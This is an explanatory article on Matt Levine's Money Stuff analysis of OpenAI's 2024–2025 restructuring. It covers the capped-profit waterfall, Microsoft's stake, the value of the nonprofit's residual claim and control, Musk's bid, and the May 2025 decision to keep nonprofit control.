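# Matt Levine's Money Stuff on OpenAI's restructuring and the nonprofit's stake, 2024–2025

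## Who was entitled to OpenAI's profits before the restructuring (to October 2024)

OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 the nonprofit, OpenAI, Inc., created a business that could take investors' money. The nonprofit kept control of the business, capped each investor's returns at a fixed multiple of the investment, and had the right to the excess. On 28 October 2025 OpenAI exchanged these profit rights for ordinary stock, of which the nonprofit received 26 percent, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. The exchange took more than a year to negotiate. People disagreed about what the nonprofit had owned, whether it got enough in return, and how much power it kept to put safety ahead of profit.

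Matt Levine, a former Goldman Sachs banker, followed the negotiation in Money Stuff, his finance newsletter for Bloomberg. He tends to analyze corporate disputes by asking who gets paid, in what order, and what each side's bankers will therefore argue. That approach suited OpenAI because its order of payment was very unusual.

### Control, business and claims on profit

Levine (2025) set out a "dumb simple model" of OpenAI in his 6 May column, *OpenAI Will Get A Bit More Normal*. In the model, a nonprofit controls OpenAI, and its mission is to build safe artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a machine as capable as people across most intellectual work) for the benefit of humanity. A for-profit company employs the staff, raises the money, builds the models and sells them. The for-profit's ownership is the complicated part. Employees, venture capitalists and Microsoft all had rights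 to different cash flows from its future profits, and until shortly before Levine wrote, every investor's cash flows had a cap.

OpenAI (2019) explained the caps when it announced the new business in March 2019. It expected to spend billions of dollars on computing, staff and AI supercomputers, and it knew of no existing legal form that would let it raise that much while still serving its mission. As a compromise, investors and employees could earn something like the payoff from a successful startup, and anything beyond that belonged to the nonprofit. If OpenAI succeeded, it expected to create "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe to investors and employees.

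The caps varied, and OpenAI negotiated each one in advance with the investor. It limited first-round returns to 100 times the investment and expected lower multiples in later rounds. An exhibit from a 2026 trial gives an example of the first-round limit. The University of Michigan had invested $20 million, and The Next Web reported that its stake carried a target of $2 billion.

Investors could not count on receiving even a capped return. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold a financial stake in the business, and only directors without one could vote on payouts. OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), which governed a related investment vehicle, put the duty to the mission above any obligation to make a profit. It also allowed the company to spend all its cash flow on research without owing its members anything. A letter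 from Not For Private Gain, a group of critics of the restructuring, quotes the same commitment to the mission from the main company's operating agreement. So any rule for dividing profits applied only to money that the nonprofit's board chose to distribute. Levine had already imagined the end result of this arrangement in November 2023, in a hypothetical quoted by Willison (2023) in which the board pays investors their capped return and goes back to serving humanity.

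### The waterfall

By October 2024 Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion, and the two companies were bargaining over how much stock that should become. Levine (2024), in *Who Owns OpenAI?*, the Money Stuff column of 21 October, took the existing terms from a Wall Street Journal report. They formed what financiers call a waterfall, a rule that divides profits in tiers and gives each claimant a different share in each tier:

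1. The first $194 million of profit went to earlier investors, and Microsoft got nothing.
2. Of the next $17.3 billion, Microsoft got 75 percent. The early investors and employees shared the other 25 percent.
3. After that Microsoft got 49 percent, employees 41 percent, other investors 8 percent and the nonprofit 2 percent, up to a total that the Journal did not give.
4. Above that total Microsoft got nothing, and all the profit went to the nonprofit.

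The second tier was meant to repay Microsoft's investment. Three quarters of $17.3 billion is about $13 billion, the amount Microsoft had invested before the October 2024 funding round. Levine thought the last $750 million, which Microsoft put into that round, was probably closer to common stock. The third tier was Microsoft's gain, and how long it lasted depended on the cap.

Levine did not know the cap on Microsoft's profits. He assumed ten times its investment, or $137.5 billion, as a plausible order of magnitude, and said this was a guess. Microsoft has collected $13 billion by the time OpenAI's total profits reach $17.5 billion, so it needs another $124.5 billion to reach the assumed cap. At 49 cents on the dollar, that takes a further $254.1 billion of profit, so Microsoft stops collecting when total profits reach about $272 billion.

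To calculate Microsoft's share of the company, Levine treated OpenAI's latest valuation by investors, $157 billion, as a crude estimate of all the profit it would ever make. Microsoft would get nothing from the first tier, $13 billion from the second and $68.4 billion from the third. That comes to $81.3 billion, or 51.8 percent.

The percentage depends on the total. The Microsoft figures in the table below are Levine's. He did not calculate the nonprofit's figures, but they follow directly from the same tiers and assumed cap.

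| OpenAI's total profits | Microsoft receives | Microsoft's share | The nonprofit receives | The nonprofit's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $0 | 0% | $0 | 0% |
| $1 billion | $0.6 billion | 60% | $0 | 0% |
| $10 billion | $7.35 billion | 73.5% | $0 | 0% |
| $20 billion | $14.2 billion | 71% | $0.05 billion | 0.3% |
| $157 billion | $81.3 billion | 51.8% | $2.8 billion | 1.8% |
| $1 trillion | $137.5 billion | 13.75% | $733 billion | 73% |

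Microsoft's share climbs to about 74 percent when profits total $17.5 billion, then falls. The nonprofit's share is close to nothing at any level of profit an ordinary successful company might earn, and becomes the largest only above that. The nonprofit held the residual claim, which is the right to whatever remained after everyone else had been paid. That claim was worth a great deal if OpenAI became one of the most profitable companies in history, and very little otherwise.

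### The actual caps

Fortune had already published a better number than Levine's guess. In January 2023, Jessica Mathews and Jeremy Kahn (2023) reported that they had seen documents for Microsoft's then-pending $10 billion investment, under which Microsoft could make as much as $92 billion, about seven times its total investment of $13 billion. Evidence in the 2026 trial of OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft confirmed the figure. GeekWire, a technology news site, reported that it appeared in a memo to Microsoft's board from the company's president, Brad Smith.

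The correction does not change Levine's figure of 51.8 percent for Microsoft's share, because at $157 billion of profit Microsoft has collected $81.3 billion and has not reached either cap. At $1 trillion of profit, the correction lowers Microsoft's share from 13.75 percent to 9.2 percent.

The more useful figure for the nonprofit is the amount of profit at which every other claimant would have collected in full. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School who testified as an expert for Musk, put it at $275 billion under the 2023 agreement, according to *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026). That sum included a capped claim for the nonprofit itself. OpenAI had valued the nonprofit's contribution of intellectual property at $60.8 million, and a hundredfold return on that was $6.08 billion, or 2.2 percent of the total. Schizer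 thought this raised questions, since Microsoft was to get about 15 times as much. His $275 billion is close to the $272 billion implied by Levine's guess, so the last row of the table barely changes, and at $1 trillion of profit the nonprofit would still have had about 73 percent.

The nonprofit's claim depended on when the profits came as well as on how large they were, because the caps were set to rise. From 2025, Microsoft's cap was to increase by 20 percent a year until OpenAI had paid it, a rate that would double it in under four years. Schizer testified that such increases would come out of the nonprofit's residual. If every holder's target grew at that rate and OpenAI paid nothing out in the meantime, the $275 billion would pass $1 trillion in eight years, and a trillion dollars of profit arriving after that would leave the nonprofit with no excess. Levine's column treats the cap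 as a fixed number, although news outlets had reported the 20 percent increase in 2023. A forum post, *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, collected those reports.

In July 2019 Amy Hood, Microsoft's finance chief, wrote to colleagues that the profit cap was larger than 90 percent of public companies, and added, "I am not sure it is terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic". The email is among more than 200 court documents that GeekWire reviewed. Hood was right that the cap would not limit Microsoft's returns in any normal future. But OpenAI had designed it for the case where profits became extraordinarily large, and most of the money would then have gone to its nonprofit.

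### Turning the waterfall into stock

In 2024, OpenAI planned to become a public benefit corporation (PBC), a type of for-profit company. The Delaware Code requires a PBC's directors to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and a public benefit named in its founding certificate. The directors owe no duty to a member of the public merely because that person has an interest in the stated benefit.

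Ordinary stock gives its owner the same percentage of every dollar of profit. The waterfall gave Microsoft 0 percent of some dollars, 75 percent of others and 49 percent of most. To swap Microsoft's rights under the waterfall for stock, the two sides had to agree on a single percentage, which they could not calculate without forecasting how much OpenAI would earn over its lifetime.

*Microsoft and OpenAI are haggling over the tech giant's stake* (Confino, 2024) cited the Journal's reporting that Microsoft had hired Morgan Stanley, and OpenAI Goldman Sachs, to negotiate how much of the stock Microsoft should get. Levine wrote that Morgan Stanley had to argue that OpenAI's profits would be modest, because Microsoft would then collect mostly in the 75 percent tier and should get about 75 percent of the stock. Goldman had to argue that profits would be enormous, so that Microsoft would reach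 its cap early and should accept 10 percent. On Levine's assumed cap, a 10 percent share implies lifetime profits of nearly $1.4 trillion. Goldman could in theory have argued instead that OpenAI would never earn enough to clear the first tier, which would entitle Microsoft to nothing, but Levine thought that argument would be harder to sell.

Neither bank had much evidence to constrain it. OpenAI expected to lose $5 billion in 2024 on revenue of $3.7 billion. *OpenAI Has a Business Plan* (Levine, 2025) quotes a 2019 interview in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he had "no idea" how the company might one day make money, and that the plan was to build a generally intelligent system and ask it how. OpenAI had also warned investors to regard their money "in the spirit of a donation", because it was hard to know what role money would play once AGI existed. Levine assumed this warning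 would be on the first page of Goldman's presentation.

Levine conceded that his sums were crude and that he was sliding between profits and the present value of profits. His method has another weakness, which matters more for the nonprofit than for Microsoft. It treats the $157 billion valuation as a single outcome, but a valuation is an average over many possible futures, and the average alone doesn't determine how tiered profits will be split. If OpenAI had a 90 percent chance of earning nothing and a 10 percent chance of earning $1.57 trillion, for example, the average would still be $157 billion. With the tenfold cap, however, Microsoft's expected share would be about 9 percent instead of 51.8 percent, and the nonprofit's would be 83 percent instead of 1.8 percent. The real odds were surely less extreme. Still, applying the waterfall to a single middling forecast undervalues the nonprofit's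 claim, because nearly all of the claim's value comes from high-profit outcomes that such a forecast leaves out.

This put OpenAI in an awkward position. Levine wrote about the bargaining as a contest between OpenAI and its largest investor, Microsoft, but a forecast of higher profits would reduce Microsoft's portion and increase the nonprofit's. If OpenAI persuaded Microsoft that profits would run to trillions, it would also have made the case that most of the company's value belonged to the nonprofit, at least if those profits came before the caps had grown too far.

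Microsoft's stake depended on more than forecasts. The two sides also had to agree on how much say Microsoft would have in running the company, and a large stake could attract antitrust regulators. Levine guessed that if Microsoft's bankers came up with 54 percent, they would round it down to 49. OpenAI also could not set the stake on its own, because investors had approval rights over changes to the company's structure. An internal OpenAI memo from June 2019, among the documents that GeekWire reviewed, gave them those rights, with votes in proportion to money contributed. Microsoft had contributed 85 percent of the money, and one of its executives later testified that the rights covered a conversion into a PBC.

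OpenAI could have become a for-profit company without abolishing the waterfall. "By the way, they don't have to do this," Levine wrote. It could have left Microsoft with its percentages of each tier and sold stock in whatever remained. Levine's explanation for why it would not is that anyone buying that stock would first have to work out what Microsoft's claim was worth, which would make new shares hard to sell, so it was easier to argue about the value once.

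That is a good reason for a company that needs to raise money, and it applies equally to the nonprofit's claim. That claim was the harder of the two to value and the more discouraging to a new investor, because it covered all profits above the caps. Levine expected the nonprofit to keep a big residual claim in the new company, and cited a report in The Information of a stake of at least 25 percent. If held as ordinary stock, that stake would give the nonprofit at least a quarter of any profits paid to shareholders, whether they were modest or in the trillions of dollars.

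## The plan to end nonprofit control and Musk's bid (December 2024 to February 2025)

On 27 December 2024 OpenAI published a plan to restructure. The existing for-profit would become a Delaware PBC with ordinary stock, and the nonprofit would exchange its interest in the business for shares in the PBC at a "fair valuation" set by independent financial advisers (OpenAI, 2024). OpenAI did not say in the announcement how many shares the nonprofit would receive.

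The plan also transferred control of OpenAI from the nonprofit to the PBC, which would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would hire staff to do charitable work "in sectors such as health care, education, and science". OpenAI presented this as a gain for the nonprofit, which it said would become one of the best-resourced charities in history. The company wrote that under the existing structure the nonprofit could not easily do more than control the for-profit. Critics thought controlling the for-profit was the most useful thing the nonprofit could do.

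OpenAI's reason was money. In 2019 it had estimated that building AGI would take about $10 billion. By the end of 2024 large companies were putting hundreds of billions into AI, and OpenAI wrote that investors at this scale needed "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". Some had already insisted on it. If OpenAI did not change its structure within two years, it had to repay the $6.6 billion it had raised in October 2024, plus 9 percent interest, according to Transformer's *Is OpenAI being fair to its non-profit?*

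The Decoder's *OpenAI's pivot to "public benefit" model draws criticism from former executives* (2024) reported that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of AI policy, saw "red flags" in the proposal. OpenAI had not explained who would hold the votes. Brundage also worried that a rich nonprofit alongside the PBC would give the PBC too much freedom to become a normal company.

The nonprofit's planned move into health care and education also raised a legal problem. Its founding certificate commits it to ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, including by conducting or funding AI research. Rose Chan Loui, who directs a center on nonprofits at UCLA's law school, explained in the 80,000 Hours interview *Elon tries to crash OpenAI's party* that a charity can redirect its existing assets to a new purpose only if the old one has become illegal, impossible, impracticable or wasteful. She thought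 OpenAI could argue only that its purpose was impracticable, because investors would not fund a company that the nonprofit controlled, and she called that "a very tough hurdle". Even if OpenAI succeeded, the new purpose would have to be as close as possible to the old one, and health care and education are not very close. Not For Private Gain later described the proposed charity as having "no explicit connection to AI safety or security".

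Chan Loui guessed that OpenAI was copying the nonprofit hospitals and Blue Cross health insurers that became for-profit companies in the 1990s. State attorneys general made them set up grantmaking foundations in exchange. Many charities' certificates have a catch-all clause permitting any lawful charitable purpose, which makes such a change easier, but OpenAI's does not have one.

### Paying a charity in shares

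When a charity's assets pass into private hands, the charity must receive fair value and use the proceeds for its charitable purpose. In a passage quoted in Arpu's *Musk's OpenAI Bid Is a Trolling Masterclass*, Levine described how this could work for OpenAI. The newly independent business would pay the nonprofit fair value for its stake, and the nonprofit would devote that payment to charity. OpenAI was losing billions of dollars a year, so it planned to pay in its own stock.

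Paying the nonprofit in the buyer's stock looks circular, because the stock is valuable only if the buyer gets what the nonprofit is selling. Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI Nonprofit Buyout* gives an example. Suppose OpenAI is worth $30 billion with the nonprofit in charge and would be worth $100 billion without it. A new company with no assets offers the nonprofit 40 percent of its shares in exchange for OpenAI. When the deal closes, the new company is worth $100 billion, so the nonprofit has $40 billion of stock in place of a business worth $30 billion, and the other shareholders have $60 billion. If the deal did not raise OpenAI's value, the new company would have to hand over all its shares to pay a fair price, and the deal would be pointless.

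The real OpenAI already had investors with claims on its profits, so the other 60 percent would not have been a gift to anyone. The example still shows who gets the gain. All of the extra $70 billion comes from the nonprofit giving up control, but the nonprofit receives only $10 billion more than its asset was worth before. The buyer gets the other $60 billion, although all it contributes is the removal of the nonprofit.

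### What the claim on profits was worth

Figures for the nonprofit's stake varied that winter. Obsolete's *Why Did Elon Musk Just Offer to Buy Control of OpenAI* cited two. In October, The Information had reported a stake of at least 25 percent, which was then worth $37.5 billion, and in late January 2025 the Financial Times reported that the nonprofit might get only around $30 billion. By February commentators were mostly using $40 billion. Transformer had found that even valuation experts could not tell whether the nonprofit was owed closer to $1 billion or $100 billion.

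Forecasts with the same average profits could produce nearly the whole of that range, because under the waterfall the nonprofit got almost nothing until the capped claims ended, at $272 billion on Levine's assumed cap for Microsoft. The table below applies his terms to three invented forecasts, each with average profits of $157 billion. Levine did not make this calculation, and the probabilities are only illustrations.

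| Forecast of OpenAI's total profits | Expected value of the nonprofit's claim | Expected value of 25% of the stock |
|---|---|---|
| $157 billion for certain | $2.8 billion | $39 billion |
| 70% chance of $50 billion, 30% chance of $407 billion | $42 billion | $39 billion |
| 90% chance of $50 billion, 10% chance of $1.12 trillion | $86 billion | $39 billion |

In the last row, the nonprofit will probably get about $650 million, its 2 percent share of the third tier if profits are $50 billion. But if profits reach $1.12 trillion, it gets the $848 billion above the caps and another $5 billion from below them, or $853 billion in total. A one-in-ten chance of $853 billion is worth about $85 billion, and the likelier outcome adds a little more to the expected value.

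The nonprofit's claim behaved like a call option, a right to buy something at a fixed price. A call option pays only if the market price ends up above the fixed price, so it becomes more valuable as the future becomes more uncertain, even if the average forecast stays the same. For the nonprofit, the equivalent of the fixed price was $272 billion of profit. A quarter of the ordinary stock, by contrast, is worth $39 billion in every row. Exchanging the claim for stock would make the nonprofit richer if OpenAI became a merely successful company, but much poorer if OpenAI achieved its goals.

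The $86 billion figure leaves out the growth of the caps and the lower value of distant profits, so it is not an estimate of the claim's value. But to price the claim fairly, OpenAI's advisers had to judge how likely enormous profits were.

Chan Loui had found a clue to the upper limit on the nonprofit's share in a tax filing, where OpenAI reported that it had no "controlled entities" as the tax code defines them. She told Transformer this probably meant that the nonprofit had a right to no more than half of future profits, or at most $78.5 billion at a valuation of $157 billion. This is weak evidence, though, because the nonprofit's share under the waterfall could exceed half if profits were large enough.

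### What control was worth

The nonprofit's second asset was its control of the company. Buyers who want a whole company usually pay more per share than those who want a few shares, and the difference is called the control premium. Obsolete put it at 20 to 30 percent in typical deals and as much as 70 percent in some. OpenAI was then discussing a new investment at a valuation of up to $300 billion, so Obsolete calculated that control could be worth $60 billion to $210 billion.

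That calculation is very rough. Buyers pay control premiums because they expect to run a company more profitably, but the nonprofit's control was valuable to its mission because the board could refuse to make money in ways it considered unsafe. What investors would pay to be rid of the board's control is therefore a separate amount from what the mission would lose without it. The first amount was clearly large. Michael Labriola, a lawyer who had advised the AI company Stability AI on fundraising, told Transformer that removing the charity's control would significantly raise OpenAI's value to investors. The repayment clause in the October round also suggests this.

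Lawyers disagreed about whether OpenAI had to pay for the nonprofit's control. Karen Blackistone, general counsel of an investment firm, told Transformer that the law did not require a separate payment on top of the nonprofit's share of the valuation. Chan Loui and Jill Horwitz, a law professor at UCLA, thought the nonprofit had to be compensated for everything of value it lost, including control and the company's dedication to a charitable purpose.

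The second amount may be impossible to state in dollars. In a November 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, Chan Loui said that the nonprofit's position was rare and "pretty hard to compensate". The advocacy group Encode went further in a court brief that Obsolete describes, calling control over AGI development a "priceless" charitable asset that the nonprofit should not sell for any sum. The brief also cited OpenAI's own view that money might lose its value after AGI. Astral Codex Ten argues more simply that the nonprofit's job was to create AI in a way that benefits humanity, and that giving $40 billion to worthy AI causes is further from that job than running OpenAI is.

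However, the nonprofit's control may already have been partly fictional. In November 2023 its board fired Altman, then reinstated him within five days when employees and investors revolted. Most of the directors who had voted to fire him then left. Chan Loui speculated to Transformer that the nonprofit might have lost control in practice, and that the best it could hope for was to "take the money and run". If the board could not use its control, that control was worth less than it appeared on paper. But investors evidently thought it was worth something, since they had made $6.6 billion conditional on ending it.

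### Musk's offer

On 10 February 2025 a group of investors led by Elon Musk offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets. Musk had left OpenAI in 2018 and later started a competitor, xAI. He was also suing to stop the restructuring, but eventually lost the case (Tufts Now, *Elon Musk Lost, but Did the Public Interest Lose Too?*, 2026). *OpenAI is not for sale* (Ghaffary and Metz, 2025) described the offer as a cash bid and listed Valor Equity Partners, Baron Capital and Joe Lonsdale's 8VC among its backers. The group also promised to match any higher bid.

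Altman rejected the bid in a post on Musk's social network X (formerly Twitter), saying "no thank you" and offering to buy Twitter for $9.74 billion. Chan Loui considered this a slip because the decision belonged to the nonprofit's board, which was supposed to deal at arm's length with the for-profit that Altman ran.

The next day Levine (2025), in *Sure Elon Musk Might Buy OpenAI*, began with Musk's 2022 purchase of Twitter. Twitter's directors had met their bankers to discuss only whether Musk's $44 billion was more than shareholders would get otherwise. They decided it was and took the deal. Many employees and users were unhappy, but the board based its decision on price.

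The newsletter *Elon bids to buy OpenAI, AI in Paris, DOGE, Gelephu* quotes Levine asking whether a nonprofit that gets a $97.4 billion hostile offer must take the highest price or may consider other things. "I do not know!" he wrote. He doubted that any nonprofit board had ever faced the problem, and thought the question sounded "completely incoherent" when put that way. Investors don't usually try to take over charities, and charities have no general duty to maximize their valuations.

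Horwitz explained to Goldman (2025), in *Elon Musk's OpenAI bid creates a legal maze and investor uncertainty*, that a person or a for-profit company cannot own a nonprofit but can buy its assets. For-profit hospital chains have often done so. In OpenAI's case, the assets would presumably be the nonprofit's control of the business and its right to profits above the caps. Musk's payment would have to go toward a charitable mission, and he would not control the nonprofit's board unless the sale contract gave him that power.

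Bret Taylor, who had chaired Twitter's board during Musk's 2022 takeover, now chaired OpenAI's. In *Bret Taylor faced off against Elon Musk in the Twitter takeover drama* (Meyer, 2025), the corporate governance scholar Charles Elson said Taylor had an easier job this time because no shareholders could press him to sell.

Levine nevertheless saw "something extremely clever" in the offer, and Arpu quotes him calling it "top-tier M&A trolling" (M&A is mergers and acquisitions). OpenAI's December plan had left it open to this. A charity that meant to keep its assets could have ignored the offer, but OpenAI's nonprofit had already announced that it would exchange its interest for fair value, and the chief executive of the company acquiring that interest sat on the nonprofit's board. The February offer was the first price named by an outsider, and it was more than twice the $40 billion that people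 were talking about.

### Whether the bid set a minimum price

Chan Loui told Goldman that the bid "sets a floor". OpenAI could still pay the nonprofit less than $97.4 billion, but it would have to explain why the assets were not worth that much or how its own offer was better. Samuel Brunson, a law school dean at Loyola University Chicago, said that if the bid was legitimate and Musk could probably find the money, it "starts to look like the fair price of the assets" (*What's behind Elon Musk's hostile bid for control of OpenAI*, Oman Observer, reprinted from The New York Times). Kelsey Piper of Vox, whom Arpu quotes, said that if she were a judge, she would find it hard to believe that $40 billion was the right value when somebody had offered nearly $100 billion.

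OpenAI replied that its board was not responsible for getting the best price. Its lawyer, Andrew Nussbaum, said that the directors' "sole fiduciary duty" was to the mission, and that a competitor did not get to decide what was best for it. This was a good answer to Musk, because a charity for the safe development of AGI could reasonably refuse any offer from a buyer it distrusted. Nell Minow, a corporate governance expert, told Meyer that the directors would need a reason unrelated to money before handing OpenAI to someone with different goals.

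The board's duty to the mission was a much weaker answer to the question of what OpenAI should pay its own nonprofit. Ghaffary and Metz quote Robert Bartlett, a law professor at Stanford, who said the board was "on perfectly solid footing" in rejecting Musk but could not ignore what the bid implied about the value of the nonprofit's assets. The board could turn down money for the mission's sake, but it didn't follow that it could give up control to other investors at a low price. A belief that the PBC would be a better steward than Musk could justify some discount. Astral Codex Ten joked that the directors could say it was worth losing $57 billion to keep Musk away from the controls. The directors would still have to make that case to the attorneys general and explain why selling control to anyone served the mission.

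The $97.4 billion bid was some evidence of fair value, but much weaker evidence than a market price would be. A competitor might pay more than an ordinary buyer because it would gain from controlling or slowing its rival. A bidder who expects a refusal can also name a high price at little risk, and Steve Jang, a venture capitalist, told Goldman that Musk probably never expected the board to accept. Musk had also tried to back out of buying Twitter, and much of his wealth was in Tesla stock, which he could not easily turn into cash.

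Musk's bid was also not as far above OpenAI's own plans as it looked. The $40 billion figure was about a quarter of the company at the October valuation of $157 billion. At the $300 billion then under discussion, a quarter would be worth $75 billion, and about 32 percent would match his bid. Chan Loui said $97.4 billion might be a good price for the nonprofit's interest if the company was worth about $156 billion, but too little if investors were valuing it at $260 billion. If OpenAI's valuation kept rising, a floor in dollars would soon stop protecting the nonprofit, which needed an adequate percentage of the company.

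### The rejection

On 12 February Musk's lawyers told the court that he would withdraw the bid if OpenAI called off its conversion. The board unanimously rejected the offer two days later. "OpenAI is not for sale," Taylor said. In a letter to the lawyers, reproduced in Thurrott's *OpenAI Formally Rejects Buyout Offer*, OpenAI argued that Musk's new conditions showed the offer was "not a bid at all". It added that even the original proposal was not in the best interests of the mission.

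Each side's position was now awkward for its other plans. OpenAI pointed out in court that Musk was offering to buy assets that, according to his own lawsuit, nobody could transfer for private gain. His offer to withdraw the bid reduced that inconsistency, since it suggested he would be content for the nonprofit to keep everything, but it also made $97.4 billion less convincing as a price. OpenAI, meanwhile, was insisting that it was not for sale while preparing to give the nonprofit stock in exchange for its control of the company.

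Four days after the rejection, *OpenAI considers new powers for its nonprofit board* (Nolan, 2025) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI was considering giving the nonprofit's board special voting rights in the new company. These would let the board overrule other investors and block hostile bids after the conversion. OpenAI would then have less control to buy from the nonprofit, and investors would get less of what they had asked for in October, when they made their money conditional on a new structure.

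## The decision to keep the nonprofit in control (May 2025)

On 5 May 2025 OpenAI (2025) announced that the nonprofit would keep control of the business, abandoning the most contested part of its December plan. It kept most of the plan. The for-profit, then a limited liability company (LLC), would still become a PBC with the same mission as the nonprofit. OpenAI also confirmed that "a normal capital structure where everyone has stock" would replace the caps. The nonprofit would become a large shareholder, with a stake supported by independent financial advisers, but OpenAI again gave no figure.

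Taylor wrote that the board made the decision after hearing from civic leaders and talking with the attorneys general of Delaware and California. The announcement did not define control. In *Did OpenAI give up, or is this just a new trap?* (2025), Chan Loui welcomed the promise but asked, "what's going to back that up?"

### Keeping control without the caps

In a letter to employees, Altman wrote that the caps had "made sense when it looked like there might be one dominant AGI effort" but no longer did, because many good companies were now building AGI. He seems to have meant that competition would keep any one company from earning the enormous profits that OpenAI had designed the caps for.

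The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Claims Nonprofit Will Retain Nominal Control*, replied that the caps make sense even without a single winner, as long as a few companies each have enough market power to earn very large profits. If competition made every company's models interchangeable, profits would stay low and the caps would do no harm. Competition might make the caps matter less, but that is not a reason to remove them. Investors who wanted the caps gone may have disliked the complexity, as Levine had suggested in October, or thought OpenAI had a real chance of reaching them.

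Altman's reason also implied that the nonprofit's claim would be cheaper to buy out, because enormous profits had become less likely. Investors had just valued OpenAI at $300 billion. On the terms Levine assumed, and ignoring the growth of the caps, a quarter of the stock would pay the nonprofit more than its old claim only if OpenAI's lifetime profits stayed below about $355 billion.

In terms of the simple model that opens Levine's column of 6 May, *OpenAI Will Get A Bit More Normal*, the decision changed the legal form of the business and turned the complicated claims on profits into stock. This would make OpenAI's ownership more normal, but the nonprofit would keep its unusual control.

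The May plan separated the nonprofit's control, which it would keep, from its profit rights, which it would exchange for stock. Levine had made a narrower point about Microsoft's claim in October 2024, when he remarked that OpenAI could become a for-profit without abolishing the waterfall. Not For Private Gain (2025), an open letter published that April, came closer to separating control from profit rights. It objected that OpenAI had never explained why simplifying its capital structure required an end to nonprofit control.

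At least one large investor accepted the change calmly. SoftBank had the right to take back $10 billion of its $30 billion investment if the restructuring failed, according to Obsolete, but SoftBank's finance chief said after the announcement that "nothing has really changed". Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, read SoftBank's press release as demanding only shares in a PBC and an end to the profit caps. Olson (2025), in *OpenAI Can’t Have It Both Ways With the Money*, suggested that investors might be the most pleased with the decision. They may never have much minded the nonprofit's control, or they may have thought the control it kept was too weak to worry about.

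### Why two attorneys general had a say

A charity has no shareholders who can sue its directors, and humanity, the beneficiary of OpenAI's nonprofit, cannot easily sue either. State law therefore gives attorneys general the job of enforcing a charity's purpose on the public's behalf. The two with authority over OpenAI were Kathy Jennings of Delaware, which chartered the nonprofit, and Rob Bonta of California, where it holds its assets.

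Not For Private Gain based much of its argument on *Oberly v. Kirby*, a 1991 Delaware Supreme Court decision. The court held that people who control a charity with a limited purpose have a "special duty" to advance that purpose and protect the charity's assets. An action that poses "a palpable and identifiable threat" to the purpose is outside the charity's legal powers and can be invalid even if directors with no conflict of interest approved it. On this reasoning, an attorney general could have asked a court to block the December plan because giving up control endangered the mission, and could also have challenged an exchange that paid the nonprofit too little.

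Bonta was already investigating. The Markup (2025) reported in January that his office had asked OpenAI how it planned to move assets out of the nonprofit. Fortune described his approval as a requirement for the restructuring. OpenAI's lawyers rejected the comparison with the health-care conversions of the 1990s, arguing that those cases relied on a statute that covers only charities that run health facilities.

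Even without such a statute, the attorneys general had a strong position because they could sue. OpenAI had to finish the restructuring by the end of 2025 to secure the full $40 billion of a funding round led by SoftBank, and a court case could easily have run past that deadline.

OpenAI credited its talks with the two offices but did not disclose what they had told it. To thezvi, the credit amounted to an admission that the first plan was illegal. That is a guess, although the attorneys general are a more likely cause of the reversal than a change of heart about corporate governance. They had not finished, either. Jennings said she would review whether the nonprofit kept "appropriate control", Bye reported in *Who will ‘control’ OpenAI?*

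### The letters

The April letter from Not For Private Gain went to both attorneys general. Its signatories included ten former OpenAI employees and the Nobel laureates Geoffrey Hinton, Oliver Hart and Joseph Stiglitz. They argued that no price could compensate the nonprofit for losing control. They compared it to a hypothetical charity for the safe development of nuclear technology that sold its control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to pay for other good works.

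The signatories also answered OpenAI's claim that it needed to restructure to compete. They wrote that winning the race to AGI would serve the mission only if humanity were better off than if a rival won. The main reason to believe that was the nonprofit's duty to humanity, which OpenAI was proposing to remove, they wrote.

They asked the attorneys general to preserve six safeguards:

- The mission comes before profit.
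- OpenAI's leaders have a duty to the mission that the attorneys general can enforce.
- Profits above the caps go to the nonprofit.
- Independent directors hold a majority on the board.
- The nonprofit owns any AGI that OpenAI builds.
- OpenAI will stop competing with a safety-conscious project that is close to AGI, and will help it instead.

On 15 May the group sent a second letter about the revised plan. Not For Private Gain (2025) called the plan a possible "step in the right direction" but found none of the six safeguards secure. The plan would eliminate the caps, and three other safeguards would disappear unless OpenAI wrote special terms to keep them. OpenAI had not disclosed its plans for the remaining two.

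OpenAI's lawyers wrote to Bonta on the same day, in reply to a separate petition from a coalition of California nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action to Protect the Charitable Nature* (2025) describes the nonprofit's control in much more detail than the public announcement. The nonprofit would have the sole power to appoint the PBC's directors and could remove them at any time, for any reason. Significant decisions, including a change to the mission or a sale of the company, would need its consent. In October, the California Attorney General (2025) wrote the powers of appointment and removal into an agreement, for as long as the nonprofit holds a special class of stock.

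The lawyers also argued that Musk's $97.4 billion bid was irrelevant because the nonprofit would keep control. They described the nonprofit's charitable assets as "principally" its capped and residual stakes in the business. On this view, OpenAI had to pay fair value for the profit rights but nothing for control. This argument holds only if the nonprofit's control stayed as strong as it had been.

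### Who could stop a dangerous model

80,000 Hours' *Don’t believe OpenAI’s “nonprofit” spin (emergency pod with Tyler Whitmer)* covers a hypothetical case in which OpenAI is about to release a lucrative model that the nonprofit's board considers unsafe. Wiblin discussed the case with Whitmer, a litigator who signed both Not For Private Gain letters.

Under the old structure, the nonprofit managed the LLC through a wholly owned company, so its board could order the LLC to cancel the release. Investors would have had little ground for complaint, because they had accepted an operating agreement that put the mission ahead of profit. If the board failed to act, an attorney general could sue it.

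The PBC's directors would make the decision. The nonprofit's board could ask them to stop the release and, if they refused, replace them. The new directors would then have to make the decision, and by that time the model might already be public.

| | The LLC | The PBC OpenAI proposed in May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who manages the business | The nonprofit, through a company it owns | A board that the nonprofit appoints |
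| What the managers owe | The mission comes before profit | Directors balance the mission, shareholders' interests and the interests of people the company affects |
| How the nonprofit stops a release | It gives an order | It persuades or replaces the directors |
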